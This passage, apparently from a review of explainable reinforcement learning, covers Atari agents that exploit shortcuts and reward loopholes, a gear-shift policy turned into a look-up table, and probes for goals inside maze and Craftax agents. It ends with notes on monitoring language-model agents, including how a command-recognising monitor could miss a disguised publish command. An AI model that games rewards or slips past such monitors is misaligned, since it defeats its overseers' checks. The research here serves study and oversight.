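Delfosse and colleagues tested this explanation by making the opponent invisible. Both the SCoBots and the neural agents then played no better than random. Maps of the image regions that mattered to the neural agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, wrongly suggesting that the agents played sensibly. When the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects, SCoBots learned to play both versions of the game.

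In Kangaroo, the problem was the reward. The player is supposed to rescue a baby kangaroo on the top floor, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. With an extra reward for moving towards the baby, the agent completed the level in every test.

Additional rewards can also create new shortcuts. In Skiing, the researchers first rewarded the agent for being close to the next two flags, but it learned to stop between them, so they had to reward speed as well. A readable policy helped them notice such problems, but they still had to know what the agent was supposed to do.

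SCoBots also need a good vocabulary of concepts. Without the calculated relations, the trees did worse in six of the nine games. The neural version did noticeably worse in only one, because a network can calculate distances itself, while a tree that compares single coordinates with thresholds can only approximate them. The object data came from the game's memory and had almost no errors. When the researchers added position errors and hid 5% of objects, the neural version still learned well in all games except Kangaroo, but they did not report the same test for the trees.

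### From a neural gear-shift controller to a look-up table

Car manufacturers can benefit from turning a network back into a table because their software has to follow the safety standard ISO 26262, which makes no provision for machine learning, and their engineers already use look-up tables. Laflamme, Doppler and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable reinforcement learning for powertrain control engineering*, used a decision tree to convert a neural policy for an automatic transmission.

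The policy chooses a gear from the car's speed, the engine speed and the position of the accelerator pedal. Laflamme and colleagues first tried to learn a Q-table directly. This required too much experience, and they had to divide each quantity into intervals by hand. They then trained a neural network with PPO, recorded its choice for a million combinations of inputs (100 values of each quantity), and fitted a small tree to the results.

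To turn the tree into a table, they collected all its thresholds. The tree had two thresholds for the car's speed, four for the engine speed and one for the pedal, which gives 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 entries. Many neighbouring entries are identical, so seven rules describe the whole policy:

| Car speed (km/h) | Engine speed (rpm) | Pedal position | Gear |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 20.45 | up to 2,091 | any | 2 |
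| 20.45 to 39.54 | up to 2,091 | any | 6 |
| up to 39.54 | above 2,091 | any | 3 |
| above 39.54 | up to 3,667 | up to half | 8 |
| above 39.54 | above 3,667 | up to half | 5 |
| above 39.54 | up to 3,485 | more than half | 6 |
| above 39.54 | above 3,485 | more than half | 4 |

The researchers noticed the fifth rule because it shifts down to gear 5 at high speed even though the driver is not pressing the pedal hard. The neural network and the existing controller both stayed in gear 8 in that situation. Laflamme and colleagues suggest an engineer could change the entry to 8 and test the table again.

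They compared the controllers in a simulated standard driving test. A fault means that the car deviated too far from the required speed for more than a second, and the test allows ten:

| Controller | Miles per gallon | Faults |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 46.50 | 8 |
| Look-up table | 40.88 | 0 |
| Existing controller | 38.76 | 8 |

The table kept about 27% of the network's improvement in fuel economy. Some of the difference may be due to the table's closer control of speed, which conflicts with saving fuel. The comparison somewhat favours the table, because the researchers looked at trees based on 34 networks and picked the smallest one that beat the existing controller in this test. In other driving tests, trees of this size generally used more fuel than the networks and gave less consistent results.

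Trees needed a depth of about nine to match the networks reliably. A tree of that depth can have 511 thresholds. If these were divided evenly among the three quantities, a table covering every combination of intervals would have about five million entries. A tree with shared tests is much more compact than such a table.

This conversion worked because the network had only three inputs, all with clear meanings. With ten inputs, a grid with 100 values per input would have 10²⁰ points. The policy still needs testing in a real car. It changes gear very often because the reward did not include comfort or wear.

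### Looking for goals inside the network

Researchers can also study the network itself instead of replacing it with rules. In the early 2020s, they still didn't know whether agents trained by reinforcement learning represent goals internally and whether these agents plan. Agents that pursue the wrong goal in new situations seemed useful for studying these questions.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined a network with 3.5 million parameters that finds cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes finds it and sometimes heads for the corner. Three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the corner, predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that the agent finds the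 cheese.

About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a grid of activations. Mini and colleagues found 11 whose activity followed the position of the cheese. To test whether these channels affected the agent's choices, they replaced the channels' activity with activity from another maze. They then checked the agent's most likely move at the point where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. The move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

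Raising just one of the 32,768 activations was also often enough to send the agent to the corresponding part of the maze. This partly answers the triviality objection to semantic encodings. The mapping from these channels to "the cheese is here" is not arbitrary, because editing the activations often has the effect that the mapping predicts.

The control was only partial. Mini and colleagues measured it by the probability per step of moving directly to the chosen square. In small mazes, this probability averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At a constant 0.695 per step, the agent would complete a ten-step route without a detour only about 2.6% of the time. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so the network must also process the cheese's position in ways they had not found.

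It is also unclear whether the channels represent a goal or only the position of an object. Mini and colleagues calculated the difference between the network's activity with and without cheese. Subtracting this difference made the agent less likely to go to the cheese, and the agent often behaved as if the cheese were absent. If the difference simply controlled the strength of a goal, adding it would have made the agent more likely to go to the cheese, but it did not.

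*Searching for Goals* describes a similar attempt with a more complex agent, a transformer with about five million parameters that plays Craftax. In this game, modelled on Minecraft, the agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. The researcher trained linear probes, simple predictors that use a network's activations, to identify the agent's next goals. The probes were accurate, but so were probes that used only the agent's input. For instance, if the input shows that the agent is next to a tree and needs wood, its next goal is easy to guess. The probes therefore provided no evidence that the network represented goals, and the researcher tried to use them to change the agent's behaviour without success.

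Changing the weights worked better. The researcher retrained copies of the agent with new rewards, such as a reward only for killing cows, then transferred the most-changed weights into the original. Transferring 500 to 50,000 weights, at most 1% of the total, was enough to match the retrained agent on the new reward.

The researcher leans towards the explanation that the training strengthened habits such as attacking nearby cows. The result does not show that the original network contained a goal that the new weights redirected. Each new behaviour also needed its own training, so the experiment did not provide a general way to give the agent an arbitrary goal.

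According to *Searching for Goals*, studies by Taufeeque and colleagues (2024, 2025) and Bush and colleagues (2025) found that another agent had learned to plan by searching both forwards and backwards, although its training method did not include a model of the environment. However, the agent's environment offered no good way to test whether researchers could redirect the search towards a new goal.

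### The distance to language-model agents

An agent based on a language model reads text and writes text, some of which other programs carry out as commands. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words and word fragments), a 1,000-token passage can take about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ forms. Even the complete text does not give the full state, because the agent's situation also includes files and websites that it has not read. In work such as GRAIL, the language model helps to describe a small game-playing agent, so this work does not show how to explain an agent that is itself based on a language model.

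Researchers could still apply some of the tabular methods in small environments. They could describe each of the corridor's six states in words, record the agent's choices, and extract a tree from the resulting table. The tree would describe the agent only for that wording, since the agent might act differently if the same state were described another way. The method of Richens and colleagues, which recovers transition probabilities from an agent's choices between goals, could also work in a small environment that meets its conditions. But its guarantee holds only if the agent achieves goals with many steps nearly as often as an optimal agent would. If the agent accepts such goals but pursues them badly, its choices may provide little information about the transition probabilities.

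Rules about the order of events carry over more easily. A monitor with two memory states could block the command to publish a program until its tests have passed, just as an automaton in the corridor records whether the agent has the key. Like a shield, the monitor does not depend on the agent's inner workings, but it needs code that reliably recognises the relevant events. That code might miss a command that publishes the program by running an unfamiliar script, since the command may not contain the word "publish".

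Researchers can also run a test similar to those that confirmed the shortcut in Pong, by removing a cue the agent may be relying on and checking whether it still completes the task. Methods for looking inside networks are already used on language models. Mini and colleagues cite several studies that steer these models by adding vectors to their activations, and the weight transfers in Craftax followed earlier work on language models. These methods can change behaviour, but they do not produce a policy a person can read.

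Other parts of the tabular work have no known counterpart for language-model agents in open environments. Without a list of states, a program cannot merge all equivalent situations or prove that a tree reproduces every decision. Without an environment model, a model checker cannot calculate the probability of failure. OMDT's upper bound on reward also has no counterpart, so if a short set of rules describes such an agent badly, nobody can tell whether a better set of the same size exists.
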